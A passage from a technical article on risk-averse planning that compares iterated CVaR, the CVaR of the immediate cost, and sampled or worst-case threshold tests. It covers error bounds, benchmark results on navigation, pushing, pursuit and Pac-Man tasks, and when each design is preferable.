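Iterated CVaR can also be lower than the CVaR of the whole run, so keeping it under a limit doesn't guarantee that the whole run's CVaR is under that limit. Suppose an episode is equally likely to reach a place that costs 2 for certain or one that costs 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. At α = 0.5 both places have a CVaR of 2, so the iterated CVaR is 2. But the worst half of all episodes is made up of the 5% that cost 10 and another 45% that cost 2, which gives a CVaR of 2.8 for the whole run.

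Sampling errors also grow with each step. The error bound contains the factor

Σ (D − k) / αᵏ, for k from 0 to D − 1

where D is the number of steps ahead. At α = 0.1 it is 123 for three steps and about 1.2 billion for ten, so the bound is useless at the ten-step horizon in the experiments. The planners still did what they were designed to do, and reduced iterated CVaR by 17% to 51% compared with planners that minimise average cost. The evaluation was crude, though. It used five sampled beliefs per step, and at α = 0.1 the CVaR of five values is just the highest one.

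*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) takes the other approach, applying CVaR only to uncertainty about the current state. It sets each action's cost to the average over the worst fraction α of the belief, then adds up expected costs as usual. Any ordinary POMDP planner can do this with a changed cost function. The factor in the sampling bound is now D(D + 1)/2, which is 55 for ten steps and doesn't depend on α. Representing the belief by a limited number of sampled states adds a separate error, which has only one factor of 1/α.

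They compared all three objectives at α = 0.1 over 500 episodes per planner. These are the results for one of the two search algorithms they used:

| Task and measure | Average cost | Iterated CVaR | CVaR of immediate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: obstacle hits | 2.28 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Pushing: collisions | 2.79 | 2.18 | 1.66 |
| Pushing: goal reached | 64% | 71% | 33% |
| Pursuit: steps in danger areas | 4.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
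| Pac-Man: ghost collisions | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

In the pursuit task, a step in a danger area earns 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 90 with probability 0.1. The average is zero, so an ordinary planner gains nothing on average by avoiding the area. In the pushing task, the object has to pass close to an obstacle, and the planner that uses the CVaR of immediate cost is so cautious that it often gives up or takes a detour. Iterated CVaR does better, with fewer collisions and a slightly higher success rate than the ordinary planner.

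The immediate-cost method doesn't control the tail of the total cost, and Pariente and Indelman warn that it may underestimate the risk of a whole run when costs at different times are strongly correlated. If the planner can see the state and knows each action's cost, the CVaR of the immediate cost is the cost itself, and the method just minimises average total cost. It would therefore not control risk in the inventory or driving problems from Rigter and colleagues' paper.

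### When each design is preferable

Sampled tests are most useful when the worst case is infinite or extremely unlikely. Suppose the only way to the goal costs 2 per attempt and works half the time. The worst-case cost is infinite, so the permission rule rejects the action at any threshold. But the chance that the total cost exceeds 20 is 1 in 1,024, so a sampled test with a limit of 1% would allow the action. The same applies to the normally distributed driving times in the Los Angeles problem.

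These tests also suit problems with too many states to sweep, because the planner only simulates from states it actually reaches. They can save time even on a moderately sized problem. In the inventory problem, a shop chooses among up to 21 order sizes at each of 10 stages, and by Hoeffding's inequality it would need about 7 million short simulations per run. That takes about 40 seconds at a million simulated steps per second with a simple continuation policy. Rigter and colleagues needed 13.5 hours to compute their two-stage policy, so the shop would have to use that policy more than 1,200 times before it took less computing than sampling. The comparison favours sampling, because the two-stage policy minimises CVaR and the tests don't.

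The single threshold gives a stronger guarantee than sampling when costs have a known maximum and the planner can calculate the worst-case cost-to-go. After a switch, the total cost stays within the threshold even if the model's probabilities are wrong, provided the model includes every possible outcome and its costs are right. A sampled test relies on those probabilities at every decision, so an error in them can bias every test in the same direction.

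A planner could also combine the two by keeping the threshold but allowing a small total probability p of exceeding it after a switch. It would carry p forward as an allowance. This would add at most p · L/α to the CVaR, where L is the average excess when the total cost exceeds the threshold. The same limit applies to outcomes missing from the worst case. Such a planner could choose *c* if its chance of costing 20 were only 1 in 10,000.
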